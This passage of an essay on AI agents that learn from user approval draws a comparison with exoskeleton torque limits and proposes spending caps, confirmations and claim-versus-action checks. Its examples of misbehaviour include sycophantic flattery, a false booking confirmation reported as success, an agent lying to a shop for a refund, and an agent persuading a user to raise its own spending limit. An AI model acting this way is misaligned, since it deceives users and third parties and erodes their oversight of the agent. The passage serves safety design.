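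This objection is convincing for matters of taste and priorities. If a user wants a gentle tone or prefers an easier day to a faster one, the agent should go along with it. The objection is much weaker for matters of fact. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation has not chosen to be deceived, and would withdraw the rating on learning that the booking didn't exist. Telling them the truth serves the goal they already have, so it isn't paternalistic.

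Advice about a personal conflict falls somewhere between the two. The agent can describe how the other person may have seen the situation without having to judge who was right. The user can then consider that perspective when deciding what to do. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to describe the other person's perspective.

### Limits that approval cannot change

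A language model rewrote the elbow exoskeleton's code, but separate software limited its torque. That limit would have stayed the same even if the wearer had asked for more torque or praised every increase. An agent needs similar limits, although they are harder to define because its actions are so varied.

| Risk | Limit for an exoskeleton | Possible limit for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Too large an action | Maximum torque | Maximum spending per purchase and per month |
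| Too sudden an action | Maximum rate of change in torque | A delay before sending sensitive messages |
| Permanent harm | No settings that could injure the wearer | Explicit confirmation before deleting files or signing contracts |
| Harm to other people | Rarely needed | No fraud, threats or disclosure of other people's secrets |

These limits should not depend on one user's approval, because approval is weakest as evidence where mistakes are most serious. A few dozen answers may be enough to learn how someone likes their emails, but they are very little evidence about rare disasters. If each purchase an agent makes has a 1% chance of being disastrous, the agent has a 74% chance of completing 30 purchases without a disaster and earning 30 good ratings. Even a perfect record over 30 purchases is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

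An agent's action may harm someone other than the user who approves it. If an agent gets a refund by lying to a shop, the user may approve. A system that learned only from that user would treat the lie as a success, and the shop could not correct the system.

A limit also has to stay outside the score that the agent maximizes. If dishonesty only subtracts points, a lie that users like enough can still score highest, as the flattering response did when its thumbs signal had half the weight. OpenAI proposed a similar kind of limit after the GPT-4o episode, saying it would block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user tests look good. This is sensible, but a check before launch can't catch what an agent later learns about one person.

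Developers will probably need several safeguards, because each leaves something out.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a rating days later | Messages and purchases that the user regrets | False beliefs that the user still holds |
| Comparing the agent's claims with a record of its actions | A failed booking reported as a success | Flattery and one-sided advice |
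| Screening training conversations with another model | Openly harmful responses | Subtler manipulation |
| Blocking a launch over bad behavior | Problems that affect many users | Flattery learned from one user after launch |
| Fixed limits on actions | Large or permanent harm | Bad advice within the limits |

Comparing the agent's claims with its actions is the best place to start, because it takes little work and doesn't require anyone to decide what is good for the user. The next step, for any agent that can spend money or contact other people, is to set fixed limits. Their main drawback is that they interrupt the user. If the agent asks for confirmation too often, users may start approving requests without reading them, so it should ask only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

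Users can set many of the limits themselves. A request to lower a spending limit should take effect immediately, since a mistake would do little harm. Raising the limit should require a deliberate change in the settings. The agent should not infer permission to raise it, even if the user has approved every purchase so far.

Some people will want limits on their own future choices. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then tries to order some. Always refusing would ignore what she wants now, and always giving in would make her original request pointless. One compromise is to let her cancel the rule but have the change take effect the next day, so that she keeps control but can't override the rule in a moment of hunger.

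### Where the comparison with exoskeletons breaks down

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a wearer's energy use, but they can agree on how to measure it. If a wearer prefers a setting that uses more energy, an engineer can calculate the extra energy and discuss it with them. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for friendship, self-respect or a well-chosen career, which people now discuss with AI. A penalty for harm works for a stroke patient's gait because clinicians can list the measurements that matter. Any such list for an agent's effect on someone's life would be controversial, and whoever wrote it would be imposing some of their own values on the user.

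An exoskeleton may change its wearer's preferences through habit, but an agent can also change a user's preferences through argument. It can give them reasons to distrust their first impression or tell them that stronger assistance is a sign of progress. Its reasons may be good, and a user who changes their mind after learning a relevant fact has benefited from the agent's influence. Banning persuasion would therefore make an agent much less useful as an adviser.

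The danger is greatest when the agent argues for more freedom for itself. An agent that keeps hitting its spending limit could truthfully point out how much time the user would save by raising it, and a busy user might agree without thinking about the risk. It would be safer to let the agent report that a limit had stopped a task but not argue for a higher one. The user could then decide on a separate settings page, with an explanation that the agent did not write.
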